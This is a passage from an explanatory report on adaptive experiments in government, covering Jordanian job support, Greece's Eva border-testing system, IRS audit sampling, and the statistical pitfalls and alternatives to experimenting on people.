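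Caria and colleagues then simulated the experiment again with two-month employment as the reward. Average employment was 11.2 percent with no support, 12.4 percent under the equal split of a standard trial and 13.4 percent under the algorithm, so the algorithm's gain of 2.2 points was nearly double the standard trial's 1.2. The simulation probably overstates the algorithm's advantage, because it treats the estimated effect in each of the 16 groups as the true effect. Some of the differences among groups must be due to chance, and in a real experiment the algorithm would gain nothing by acting on those.

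Most of the loss from exploration fell on the Syrians who did not get cash. If each arm had about a quarter of the Syrians, about 1,250 people went without cash, and the four-month estimates imply that they missed out on about 38 jobs. Nobody could have known this in advance, but staff already expected cash to work best. When the programme began, the researchers asked them to predict the six-week results, with a prize for accuracy. The median forecast among local staff was that 20 percent of people with cash would find work, compared with 10 percent with information, 9 percent with planning and 2.25 percent in the control group. By that forecast, a person's chance of finding work was almost 18 percentage points lower in the control group than with cash. Senior staff in New York predicted 7 percent for cash and 3 percent for the control group. Both offices correctly ranked cash first but greatly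 overestimated its effect at six weeks.

The programme also could not show whether the gains lasted, because the researchers cancelled a planned six-month survey when Jordan went into Covid-19 lockdown.

### A second look at the Jordanian data

In *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (October 2026), Whitehouse, Brunskill and Syrgkanis reanalysed the experiment. They asked how much higher employment would be if each group got the arm that was best for it than if everyone got only the control package.

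This is hard to estimate because the same data are used both to pick the best arm and to measure how good it is. If all four arms were equally effective, one would still come out ahead by luck in each of the 16 groups, and a policy made up of those winners would look better than the control package. The original analysis reduces this problem by pulling each group's estimates towards those of the other groups. That works if the statistical model is right, but Whitehouse and colleagues point out that the method's guarantees assume a single best arm in every group, and the data offer little evidence for one. They instead learned a policy from earlier participants and tested it on later ones, updating it at the start of each day.

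The table shows the estimated gains in percentage points, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. Whitehouse and colleagues calculated both columns from the public data.

| Group and date | Original method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, six weeks | 1.7 (0.1 to 3.3) | 0.3 (−2.0 to 2.5) |
| Everyone, two months | 4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) | 2.1 (−1.5 to 5.7) |
| Everyone, four months | 2.7 (0.6 to 4.9) | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.5) |
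| Syrians, two months | 8.3 (4.1 to 12.6) | 7.1 (1.3 to 13.0) |
| Syrians, four months | 5.0 (1.5 to 8.7) | 3.4 (−0.7 to 7.5) |

Under the new method, the intervals for the whole sample include zero at all three dates, and the only clear gain is among Syrians at two months. These results do not show that the support failed, because the method tends to underestimate effects in small samples, where the policies it tests early on are based on little data.

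Whitehouse and colleagues take that gain as evidence for personalising support. But it is measured against the control package, not the best single programme for everyone, so it is stronger evidence for giving support at all than for personalising it. Cash alone raised Syrians' two-month employment by 5.2 points, and the learned policies chose cash for many of the groups. Giving every Syrian jobseeker the grant might have achieved most of the 7.1 points without an algorithm.

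### Border testing in Greece

Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020 but could test only a fraction of them for Covid-19. It originally planned to choose arrivals at random. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes Eva, the system Greece used instead at all 40 of its points of entry from 6 August to 1 November.

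Each household had to complete a form at least a day before arriving. In August and September, Eva processed forms from about 41,830 households a day and selected about 17 percent of arriving households for a test. It sorted travellers into types, mostly by country, with separate types for a few regions whose results stood out. Each day it estimated the infection rate for every type and allocated the available tests. Laboratories returned results within 24 to 48 hours, and Eva used them in its next estimates.

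Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers carried the virus, so a single positive test could badly distort the estimate for a country with few visitors. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, explain how Eva dealt with this. It mixed each type's own results with the typical rate across all types:

estimated rate = (S × typical rate + positive tests) / (S + tests)

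Here S works like a number of imaginary tests added to a type's real ones, with positives at the typical rate, which Eva calculated from the data. If S is 450 and the typical rate is 0.2 percent, one positive in 50 real tests gives an estimate of 0.38 percent instead of 2 percent. After thousands of real tests, the type's own results would mostly determine the estimate.

Eva then gave each type a risk score that increased with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty about that rate, much as in an upper confidence bound rule. It therefore deliberately tested some types of traveller on which it had little data. Infection rates could jump within days. If Eva had tested only the types with the highest estimated rates, it would soon have had no recent results for the others, leaving what Bastani and colleagues call a "blind spot" where an outbreak could go unnoticed. In India, exploration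 could decrease as evidence built up about the best kind of call, but Eva had to keep exploring because it discarded results that were more than 16 days old.

Greece could not have found the missing information in published data. Bastani and colleagues trained models to predict which countries' travellers had infection rates above 0.5 percent, using published figures on cases, deaths and testing. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Published case numbers also lagged behind the rates among travellers, typically by about nine days.

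Slow laboratory results could have led to too much exploration. Estimates for an uncertain traveller type stay uncertain until results come back, so an ordinary bandit algorithm keeps sending tests to that type, potentially thousands. Eva avoided this by updating its uncertainty as soon as it allocated a test, as if the expected result had already arrived. When Bastani and colleagues reran the allocation for 1 September without this step, the algorithm sent far too many tests to travellers from low-risk countries. Even with this step, some of their collaborators at first considered exploration tests a waste. The team used charts with wide error bars to explain that a type with a moderate estimate might still pose a serious risk.

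In the peak season, Eva caught an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. The ratio fell to 1.36 in October because there were fewer visitors and border staff could test about 31 percent of them. The advantage would disappear if they could test everyone. Compared with testing travellers in proportion to their country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests, Eva caught 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections in the peak season and 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October.

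All of these ratios come from a counterfactual analysis, since Greece did not run the alternatives. The analysis relies on knowing each traveller's chance of being tested. Suppose that 1,000 people arrive from each of two countries, X and Y. Staff test 40 percent of those from X and find 8 infections, and test 10 percent of those from Y and find 1. The likely totals are 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 infected travellers from X and 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 from Y. Testing 25 percent of travellers from each country would use the same 500 tests and find about 7.5 infections instead of 9, so targeting is 1.2 times as effective. The method also depends on exploration, because without testing some travellers from Y, there would be no results from which to estimate that country's total.

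This is a reasonable way to estimate how many infections a different testing rule would have found. It does not show how many infections Eva prevented inside Greece, and the people who built the system also evaluated it.

Eva assigned tests by itself, but it only advised on whether to require travellers from a given country to show a negative test before they came. Officials made that more consequential decision themselves because they wanted to be able to weigh other considerations. The requirement reduced non-essential travel from a country by about 39 percent. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting on Eva's early warnings kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7 percent of the number Eva caught in the peak season.

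Eva selected about 5,400 travellers a day for testing, and each had to spend 24 to 48 hours of their trip in isolation while waiting for a result. Random testing with the same number of tests would have required just as many people to isolate. But to catch as many infections as Eva did in the peak season, random testing would have needed 85 percent more tests, so 85 percent more people would have had to isolate.

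### Tax audits in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps exploration and exploitation in separate programmes. Its operational audits concentrate on returns that seem likely to understate the tax due. For its research audits, the IRS draws a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, sampling some classes of taxpayer more heavily than others, and examines them almost line by line. It uses the results to estimate how much tax people fail to report and to train the scoring system that helps select returns for operational audits.

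Random audits often examine people who have done nothing wrong. In *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) worked with the IRS on data from its research audits for 2006 to 2014. When they selected returns at random from these data, 53 percent of the audits changed the tax owed by less than $200, which they counted as no change. At 15,000 audits a year, that would be about 8,000 taxpayers.

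Henderson and colleagues wanted to know whether a single set of audits could both raise revenue and give an unbiased estimate of unpaid tax. Their method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, works as follows:

1. A model uses 500 items of information from each return to predict how much extra tax an audit would find.
2. The IRS can reserve some audits for the returns with the very highest predictions.
3. The algorithm converts the other predictions into scores and puts returns with similar scores into the same bin. An adjustable setting determines how strongly the scores favour returns with high predictions.
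4. For each remaining audit, the algorithm picks a bin, with a probability proportional to the bin's average score, and then picks a return from that bin at random.

Suppose there are 50 audits to allocate this way among 1,000 low-risk returns, 400 medium-risk ones and 100 high-risk ones, with average scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. On average, the bins get 5, 15 and 30 audits. A high-risk return therefore has a 30 percent chance of an audit and a low-risk return a 0.5 percent chance.

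Because every return has a known chance of selection, the IRS can correct for the imbalance by dividing each result by that chance. An audit in the low-risk bin counts 200 times and one in the high-risk bin 3.3 times. This correction, the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, gives the right answer on average. But one large surprise in the low-risk bin, multiplied by 200, can distort the national estimate. The IRS can limit this by setting a minimum probability for each bin, though it would give up some revenue.

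Henderson and colleagues tested several rules by treating the past research audits as the whole population. Each rule could select 600 returns a year from more than 10,000, and the results became available a year later. The researchers repeated the test on 20 subsets of the data. Bias is the difference between the mean estimate of average unpaid tax across repetitions and the true value, and spread is how much the estimates varied.

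| Rule | Extra tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, highest revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Always the highest prediction | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |

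Adaptive Bin Sampling found more than three times as much tax as random selection and avoided many fruitless audits. Its estimates were right on average, but each was much less reliable than an estimate from a random sample of the same size. Giving up $1 million of the $41.5 million in tax it found reduced the spread of its estimates by about a fifth.

The rule that always chose the highest prediction found the most tax, but its lead over the other non-random rules was within the margin of error. Apparently the returns were so varied that the rule learned enough without exploring on purpose. It started with two years of random audits and chose from a pool that was itself a random sample, so it might do worse on the full population. In this test, deliberate exploration was needed more for measurement than for revenue. A 16.4 percent bias would be serious, since it comes to about $72 billion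 when applied to the $441 billion tax gap that Henderson and colleagues cite.

The test used past audits, so it could not measure how taxpayers would respond to a new selection method. Henderson and colleagues wrote that the IRS was incorporating the results of this and related research into its audit selection, which falls short of adopting Adaptive Bin Sampling itself.

Even then, the number of random audits had been falling for years, and there was pressure to cut it further. TIGTA (2025), the inspector general that oversees the IRS, reports that the agency's staff has since fallen from about 103,000 to 77,000 between January and May 2025. The enforcement arm had lost about 5,000 people by the start of 2026 and was on course to lose another 5,000 in the following year, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. These figures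 do not separate research audits from other enforcement, so they don't show how large the random programme is in 2026.

If it has shrunk, the effect may take years to appear. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12 percent in the first five months of the 2026 fiscal year, but an agency can keep collecting money for some time while its knowledge of who underpays goes out of date. The tax gap is also larger than before. Taxgirl (2026), a tax news site, puts it at $696 billion, including $539 billion from people reporting less than they owe.

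### When the algorithm hands out burdens

In India and Jordan, the algorithm optimised for an outcome that was also good for the participant. A jobseeker moved to the leading arm had a better chance of finding work, so exploitation served both the programme and the person. This is the usual argument for adaptive experiments on people. It does not apply to border tests and tax audits, where the reward is an infection caught or a tax debt recovered, and the benefit goes mainly to the public. Most people would be better off not being tested or audited, whether the algorithm was exploring or exploiting.

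Besides taking participants' time, exploration in these programmes uses tests and audits that could have gone to likelier candidates. In the audit experiment, choosing entirely at random found $28.8 million less than Adaptive Bin Sampling. In Greece, the equivalent loss was infected travellers who crossed the border while staff tested other people to gather information.

The difference in who bears the burden is clearest in audits, where exploitation mostly affects people who probably owe money and exploration mostly affects people who probably do not. Even so, more than a third of audits under the most profitable rule changed nothing. At the Greek border, almost everyone who isolated was healthy under any rule, and it made no practical difference to them whether the test was meant to catch an infection or to gather information. Among travellers from one country that Eva prioritised on 1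 September, the estimated infection rate was 2.89 per 1,000, so about 997 of every 1,000 people tested would have isolated without being infected. For a low-risk country with a rate of 0.54 per 1,000, the figure would have been more than 999.

A rule that rewards uncertainty can also single out a particular group. Henderson and colleagues found that an upper confidence bound rule, which adds a bonus for uncertainty, audited people with high incomes more often than a rule that followed the highest predictions, without recovering more tax. The model's predictions were least accurate for high incomes, so the bonus favoured those returns. In a job programme, the same bonus would give a poorly understood group more of an unproven kind of help instead of more audits.

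## When do adaptive experiments mislead the governments that run them?

An adaptive experiment can treat its participants well and still mislead the government about its policies. Earlier results determine which data the government collects next, so an early fluke can affect both the choice of policy and the evidence for that choice. Slow outcomes, spillovers and inconsistent inspectors produce misleading figures in ordinary trials too, but in an adaptive experiment an algorithm acts on those figures while the experiment is still running.

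### Why unlucky policies look worse than they are

Suppose programme B gets 25 percent of jobseekers into work, and 64 towns each try it on one person. If that person finds work, the town gives B to a second person. If not, it drops B. With average luck, 48 towns drop B and record a success rate of zero. In the other 16, the second person finds work in 4 towns, which record a rate of 100 percent, but not in the remaining 12, which record 50 percent. The average of the 64 recorded rates is 15.6 percent, below the true rate of 25 percent.

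The error comes from the rule for collecting data. Like always choosing the option that is ahead, this rule lets later results correct a lucky start but not an unlucky one. The 80 results from all the towns include 20 jobs, or exactly 25 percent, but a government that runs one experiment sees only one town's results.

Much milder rules have the same effect. Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, simulated an experiment with two equally good arms. It split people equally for the first half, then sent 90 percent of the rest to whichever arm was ahead. On average, the plain mean of an arm's results was still too low.

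### Weighting each result by its probability

The usual correction is the one that Adaptive Bin Sampling applied to tax audits, except that the probabilities now depend on earlier results. The inverse-probability-weighted estimator for an arm is

estimate = (1/T) × sum of (result ÷ probability of getting the arm)

where the sum covers the people who got the arm and T counts everyone in the experiment. Suppose that a town whose first jobseeker fails to find work still gives B to the second with a probability of 25 percent, and otherwise uses another programme. A success by that second person then counts four times.

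| First person in B | Second person | Towns | Plain average | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found work | Got B, found work | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| Found work | Got B, no work | 12 | 50% | 50% |
| No work | Got B, found work | 3 | 50% | 200% |
| No work | Got B, no work | 9 | 0% | 0% |
| No work | Got another programme | 36 | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all towns | | 64 | 18% | 25% |

The weighted estimate is right on average, but three towns would report an impossible success rate of 200 percent. If the probability were 1 percent instead of 25 percent, one late success would produce an estimate of 5,000 percent. If it were zero, there would be no late successes for the weights to scale up, and the bias would remain. The estimator therefore needs every probability to stay above zero, and preferably well above it.

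Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable even with a 10 percent minimum. In Hadad and colleagues' simulation, the weighted estimate for an arm that starts badly has a standard error about twice as large as for one that starts well. Across repeated experiments, this mix of precise and imprecise estimates does not follow the bell curve that ordinary intervals assume, even with a million participants. Hadad and colleagues correct this with a second set of weights, multiplying each term by the square root of its assignment probability. This evens out the terms' contributions to the variance, which are otherwise roughly proportional to 1 divided by that probability. The method introduces a small bias that disappears in large samples. It cannot produce a reliable estimate for an arm that the algorithm stopped assigning after a handful of people.

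How quickly the assignment probabilities may fall depends on the estimation method. *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026) simulates an experiment with 200 people in which the probability of being assigned to the trailing arm shrinks over time. The weighted estimates became increasingly lopsided when that probability fell faster than 1/√t, where t is the number of people assigned so far (1/√t is about 7 percent for the last person). Whitehouse and colleagues, who reanalysed the Jordanian job-support data, proved that their method works even if probabilities fall almost as fast as 1/t.

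A simpler option is to mix some purely random assignment into whatever adaptive rule the agency prefers, as tempered Thompson sampling does. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) builds on such a design by Liang and Bojinov. Its confidence intervals stay valid however often officials check the results, including in experiments with batches or more than two treatments. However, the added random assignment increases in-sample regret, meaning worse average outcomes for participants during the experiment, and intervals that allow for constant checking tend to be wide.

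Other recent methods answer narrower questions:

- **Is one of two policies better, after a single update?** Niu and Ren (2026), in *Assumption-lean weak limits and tests for two-stage adaptive experiments*, simulate the irregular distribution that the estimates follow and use it in place of the bell curve. No test they compared was the most powerful for every kind of outcome.
- **Does any policy beat a known benchmark?** Imbens, Masoero and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration Experiments*, show that this is much easier to test than which policy is best. If no arm beats the benchmark, no way of choosing among them can beat it on average, so their tests allow almost any adaptive rule that tries each arm at least twice.
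- **How well would the algorithm do if the agency ran it again?** Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, estimate each arm's results from the data, rerun the algorithm many times on simulated people, and widen the interval to allow for errors in the simulation.

These methods have rarely been used in the field. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 36 health studies published between 2010 and October 2025, only five of which described actual trials or a deployed system. No single correction was standard across the studies. Bias was relevant to 35 of them, but only eight measured it.

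The review also shows that an adaptive trial's ability to detect a real difference depends heavily on its design. In a simulated trial with 600 people, an adaptive design with a matching analysis detected the difference 85 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for an ordinary trial. In another simulation with 116 people, an adaptive trial that assigned 88 percent of them to the better treatment detected the difference only 24 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent under an equal split. An agency should therefore simulate its design and analysis together before it enrols anyone.

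### Learning whom to target

Targeting needs more data because the government has to compare policies within each group, but a contextual bandit may soon stop trying some policies on some groups. In *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving*, Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues (2022) wanted a rule for choosing a charity based on a person's age, politics and other survey answers. Each participant saw one of eight charities and rated, from −10 to 10, how people like them would feel about a $1,000 donation to it.

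They first used pilot data to simulate several ways of running the experiment. These are the results for the simulated population in which people differed most:

| Rule | Average rating under the learned policy | In-sample regret |
|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 6.031 | 5.553 |
| Thompson sampling | 5.994 | 4.179 |
| Exploration sampling | 6.028 | 4.325 |
| Top-two Thompson sampling | 6.014 | 4.315 |
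| TreeBagging, the modified rule | 6.096 | 4.439 |

In all four simulated populations, the equal split led to a better targeting policy than the three standard adaptive rules, but always by less than 1 percent. Athey and colleagues suspect that the standard rules discarded charities too quickly. Exploration sampling clearly beat an equal split in Kasy and Sautmann's simulations, but the goal there was only to find one policy for everyone.

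TreeBagging works as follows:

1. Draw 50 random samples from the results so far, and fit a decision tree to each that recommends a charity for each type of person.
2. Show the next person each charity with a probability equal to the share of trees that recommend it, but never less than t^(−1/16)/8, where t is the person's place in the sequence.
3. At the end, keep the four charities that the trees recommended most often, and learn the final policy from those results alone.

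The minimum falls only from 12.5 percent for the first person to about 8 percent for the 1,500th. In the simulations, TreeBagging learned a policy about 1 percent better than the one learned from an equal split. Its in-sample regret was a fifth lower than the equal split's, but higher than that of the standard adaptive rules.

In December 2021, the researchers ran TreeBagging on about 1,500 people and tested the resulting policy on about 1,500 others. The targeted policy had an average rating of 5.65, compared with 4.69 for showing everyone Greenpeace. The gain came from people whom the policy matched with the National Rifle Association. The policy also matched 125 people with Planned Parenthood who would have rated Greenpeace about two points higher. The researchers found this mistake by using a separate test group, which left half of the participants out of the learning phase.

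The experiment was also set up to make targeting look useful. In the pilots, the Salvation Army appealed to so many groups that targeting had no clear advantage over showing that charity to everyone, so the researchers removed the Salvation Army from the options. When they repeated the simulations with the new data, TreeBagging still did slightly better than the equal split, but the equal split no longer consistently beat the standard adaptive rules. The case for a slowly falling minimum is therefore stronger than the case for giving up adaptive assignment.

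### When conditions change during the experiment

Suppose the employment service starts in summer, when jobs are plentiful, and splits 1,000 people equally between A and B. B does better, so in winter the algorithm assigns 900 of the next 1,000 people to B.

| Season | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | 200 jobs from 500 people (40%) | 225 jobs from 500 people (45%) |
| Winter | 20 jobs from 100 people (20%) | 225 jobs from 900 people (25%) |
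| Both | 220 jobs from 600 people (36.7%) | 450 jobs from 1,400 people (32.1%) |

Programme B is five percentage points better in each season, yet A looks better overall because most of B's participants looked for work in winter. An algorithm that used the overall rates would start moving people back to A. A fixed split avoids this because both programmes get the same mix of seasons. Inverse-probability weighting also recovers the correct rates here, 30 percent for A and 35 percent for B.

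*Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation* (Qin and Russo, 2022) builds the correction into the assignment rule. Its method, deconfounded Thompson sampling, estimates how each arm performs under each condition, averages those estimates using the mix of conditions expected after the experiment, and assigns people to arms according to each arm's chance of being best on that average. In a simulated week-long experiment with 700 people, where results varied by day, the method led to a nearly optimal final choice and had less in-sample regret than an equal split, while ordinary Thompson sampling didn't gather enough information to choose well. An agency using the method must know or model which conditions matter and wait for them to occur, because summer data can't show how a programme performs in winter.

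The problem is harder when the programmes' relative effects also change and officials want to know the current effects. Sahu and Wells (2026), in *The Price of Current-Effect Inference in Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits*, prove that the agency must then keep returning to every programme, even if the same one is always best. To measure an effect to within a margin w, it needs on the order of 1/w² recent results per programme. If effects drift steadily, those results go out of date after a time proportional to w, so the number of refreshes grows as 1/w and the total sampling they require grows as 1/w³. Halving the margin multiplies this sampling by about eight, compared with four if nothing changes. Sahu and Wells also provide an algorithm that comes close to the minimum sampling, but the agency must give it a limit on how fast conditions can change. The agency can't always learn that limit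 from the data, because it may miss a sudden change in a programme it rarely tries.

Tests on real data suggest that drift is a serious practical problem. *AExGym* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared algorithms across 241 settings built from the online retailer ASOS's experiments, which included natural changes over time. Every adaptive method was worse than an equal split at finding the best arm. Batching also mattered. One version of Thompson sampling easily beat the equal split when it updated after every person, but did worse when it updated only after large batches.

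### Slow and misleading outcomes

An adaptive experiment becomes more like a fixed trial the longer its results take to arrive. For example, a service that enrols 1,000 people a month and waits six months for results will have assigned 6,000 people before it can learn from any of them.

Delays also distort comparisons when they differ among arms. Brazil's federal anti-corruption agency, for example, has to choose the next year's audits of local governments while earlier ones are still under way, and some take years. Henderson and colleagues point out in *Beyond Ads* that the time an audit takes probably depends on the local government's size and make-up. If so, the early results would overrepresent the kinds of local government that are quickest to audit. An agency can avoid this by counting each case only after the same fixed period, but that makes the algorithm slower to adapt.

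A proxy outcome gives results sooner but may favour the wrong policy. Suppose a government is comparing a one-day interview workshop with a three-month course. After six weeks, nobody on the course has a job, so an algorithm rewarded for six-week employment will move nearly everyone to the workshop. In Jordan, every arm had a minimum share of participants, so the researchers could still compare the arms using later surveys, but this did not help the people whom the algorithm had assigned using the six-week measure.

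### Spillovers between people

In a hypothetical town, 200 jobseekers compete for 40 vacancies. An employment service coaches 100 of them, who get 25 of the jobs, while the other 100 get 15. Coaching appears to raise the employment rate from 15 to 25 percent. But if the service coached everyone, there would still be 40 jobs, and the rate would be 20 percent with or without coaching. An experiment that kept the split equal would mislead officials just as much, but an adaptive algorithm would respond to the apparent benefit by expanding the coaching during the experiment.

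Spillovers can also be beneficial, as when vaccinating one person protects their contacts. Gleich, Laber and Volfovsky (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Learning Under Unknown Network Interference*, simulated treatments on two real networks, one of 63 households in a village and one of 121 pupils at a school. When Thompson sampling ignored spillovers, its total shortfall from the best achievable result kept growing at a steady rate, because it never learned whom to treat for the greatest overall benefit. Their method also learns who affects whom. In each round it draws a plausible network and set of effects based on the evidence so far, treats the people who would produce the best total result if that draw were true, and adds the results to the evidence.

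Earlier adaptive methods required a known network, worked with whole clusters of people, or could handle only about a dozen individuals. Gleich and colleagues' method handled 1,000 people when each person's outcome depended in a simple way on how many neighbours were treated. But it treats the same people repeatedly and observes everyone's outcome each time. That might suit a school programme, but not an employment service that assigns each jobseeker once. Such a service could instead assign whole towns, which would keep most spillovers within a single arm but leave far fewer units to compare.

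### Inspectors and feedback loops

Regulators often depend on people to measure the reward. Henderson and colleagues cite evidence that two health inspectors can give the same restaurant very different scores. Suppose restaurants in two districts are equally clean, but a strict inspector finds violations in 40 percent of visits in one district and a lenient inspector finds them in 20 percent in the other. An algorithm rewarded for finding violations will send more inspections to the strict inspector's district. Rotating inspectors at random would remove the false difference, but inspectors would travel more and know each district less well. An algorithm could also estimate each inspector's strictness, but it can't distinguish strictness from the condition of the restaurants if the inspectors' districts never overlap.

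A feedback loop can form even when every inspector is accurate. An agency finds violations only where it looks, so a factory that it never visits keeps a clean record and stays low on the inspection list. Henderson and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which one site gets nearly all the visits while a worse polluter gets almost none. They cite work by Ensign and colleagues showing that predictive policing algorithms can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods even when crime rates are random. Companies could also exploit the loop. If similar firms jointly fought every audit until it failed, the algorithm might learn to stop selecting any of them.

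The remedy is to make some visits at random, as the IRS does with its research audits. If targeted visits find violations 30 percent of the time and random ones 10 percent, making 100 of 1,000 annual visits random means finding about 20 fewer violations a year, but the agency learns whether its targeting still works.

### The advertisement fallacy

Henderson and colleagues argue that methods designed for online advertising do not transfer directly to government. They call the opposite assumption the "advertisement fallacy", and note that agencies make the same mistake when they buy off-the-shelf systems. An advertiser usually learns within seconds whether someone clicked, has one main measure of success, and loses little by showing the wrong advert. A regulator may wait years for a few results, which depend on an inspector's judgement. It may have a legal duty to estimate how common violations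 are as well as to find them. When a food-safety law changes, inspectors may start recording different information, so a model trained on the old records no longer fits.

Government decisions also need acceptable reasons. In the United States, courts can overturn agency actions that are "arbitrary and capricious", which might rule out relying on correlations that have no causal basis. Henderson and colleagues give the example of a medical model that learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, but it existed because doctors treated asthmatic patients quickly and thoroughly. A system that used the model to allocate care would have given asthmatic patients less, although they needed more.

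Governments can still reasonably use adaptive methods. Henderson and colleagues think that an explicit rule can be easier to inspect and correct than officials' unwritten habits. They recommend introducing such systems gradually, testing them under difficult conditions and overseeing them continuously after purchase. Greece's border-testing system supports their view that the methods need adapting, because it worked only after its designers had dealt with slow laboratory results and rapidly changing infection rates. The ASOS results suggest that standard adaptive methods can fail in online business too.

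In 2024, Wang and colleagues knew of no specialised algorithm that could handle even two of the main practical difficulties at once, such as batches and changing conditions. Mixing random assignment into an adaptive rule now allows valid estimates under both, but only of a policy's average effect over the experiment. The algorithm may still move people towards the wrong policy while the experiment runs.

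## Can governments learn enough without experimenting on people?

An experiment that causes some people to lose their jobs is easier to defend if the government could not have learned the same thing with less harm. It might instead reuse old records, look for accidental differences in who got which policy, rely on the natural variety among people, or run a simulation. Each works for some questions, but several depend on earlier experiments.

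### Reusing past records

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one policy would have done using records from a time when another was in force. The estimate of how many infections random border testing would have caught in Greece was an example. Suppose the employment service has records on 1,000 jobseekers over fifty, of whom 900 got programme A and 100 got B, and wants to know how the whole group would have done under B. It could train a model to predict each person's chance of finding work under B, but the answer will be wrong if the model is. It could also use inverse-probability weighting, but the answer will be noisy if few people got B. The doubly robust estimator combines the two:

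estimate = average of [prediction + weight × (actual result − prediction)]

For people who got B, the weight is 1 divided by their probability of getting it, and for everyone else it is zero. Suppose the model predicts a 30 percent success rate under B, but only 26 of the 100 people who got B found work. The correction is 0.1 × 10 × (0.26 − 0.30) = −0.04, which lowers the estimate to 26 percent. In large samples, the estimator is right if either the predictions or the probabilities are right.

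If all 1,000 people had got A, there would be no results to weight, and any prediction for B would have to come from younger people. This would violate a condition called overlap, which requires every kind of person to have had some chance of getting the policy that the new rule would give them. Opocher (2026) notes in *Producing Policy Recommendations* that theoretical work on policy choice often assumes a strict form, in which those chances never fall below a fixed minimum. A new policy fails even the weaker form, because nobody has had it.

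The records must also include everything that influenced both the assignment and the outcome. If caseworkers sent their most motivated clients to B without recording why, B will look better than it is. A past randomised trial avoids this problem and provides overlap for the arms it tested, but its participants have already borne the burden of exploration.

Job training has been the main test case. In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde asked whether researchers could have measured the effect of a US training programme without its randomised trial, which had found a gain of about $900 a year. As Imbens and Xu explain in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, he replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys. His study and others like it found that such comparisons did not reliably match trial results.

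Better data have made estimates without experiments more accurate. Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, used tax records covering 327 million American adults to predict what trainees would have earned without training. They compared the resulting estimates with those from 37 randomised trials. The typical error was about as large as the trials' own, and 60 percent smaller than with earlier, simpler models. This matters because fewer than 1 percent of the roughly 5,000 US job-training programmes have ever had a randomised trial.

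Tax records may miss relevant factors, such as motivation, so Chetty and colleagues use the 37 trials to measure how far off their estimates tend to be, and apply that margin of error to programmes without a trial. They could not have known the margin without the trials. Chetty also leads an organisation that uses these methods to invest in training programmes, which gives him a stake in their success.

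### Using an old trial to decide on a new one

Off-policy evaluation can also help an agency decide whether an adaptive experiment is worth running. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the doubly robust estimator to data from a completed fixed trial to compare rules that target individuals with rules that treat everyone alike. If targeting offers no clear gain, the agency can avoid the added complexity.

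One simulated population has three groups. The first succeeds 80 percent of the time with treatment and 10 percent without, the second succeeds 50 percent of the time either way, and the third succeeds 10 percent of the time with treatment and 80 percent without. If the groups are equally large, perfect targeting succeeds 70 percent of the time and any single policy only 47 percent. The best adaptive rules came close to perfect targeting. Targeting offered no benefit in simulations where everyone responded alike.

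Alves and colleagues then applied the method to three public datasets. The results favoured adaptive assignment for online advertising data from the company Criteo but not for an email marketing trial with 64,000 customers. They were least clear for the only public programme, the job-training programme that LaLonde studied. On 614 records from that programme, the method could not clearly separate the best adaptive rules from the best fixed ones, partly because of poor overlap. The method also scores each rule as if it had finished learning, so it does not fully count losses while the rule learns. The follow-up simulations include a learning phase but assume that conditions stay exactly as they were in the original data.

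### Differences that already exist

Governments often treat similar people differently for reasons unrelated to research. If the difference is close to random, economists call it a natural experiment. How the difference arose determines what researchers can learn from it.

**Lotteries** are the closest to a randomised trial. Suppose a training course has more applicants than places, so the employment service draws lots. Sixty percent of winners take the course, and 10 percent of losers take it elsewhere. Later, 25 percent of winners and 22 percent of losers have jobs, so the offer raised employment by three percentage points. If winning affects employment only by leading people to take the course, the effect on those who took it because they won is 3 ÷ (0.60 − 0.10) = 6 percentage points. This estimate does not cover people who did not apply.

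**Waiting lists** let governments compare people who have started a programme with similar people who are still waiting. If the wait is three months, the comparison shows the effect over three months but not over two years, because by then everyone has taken part. The comparison also fails if staff move urgent cases to the front, or if people put off looking for work while they wait.

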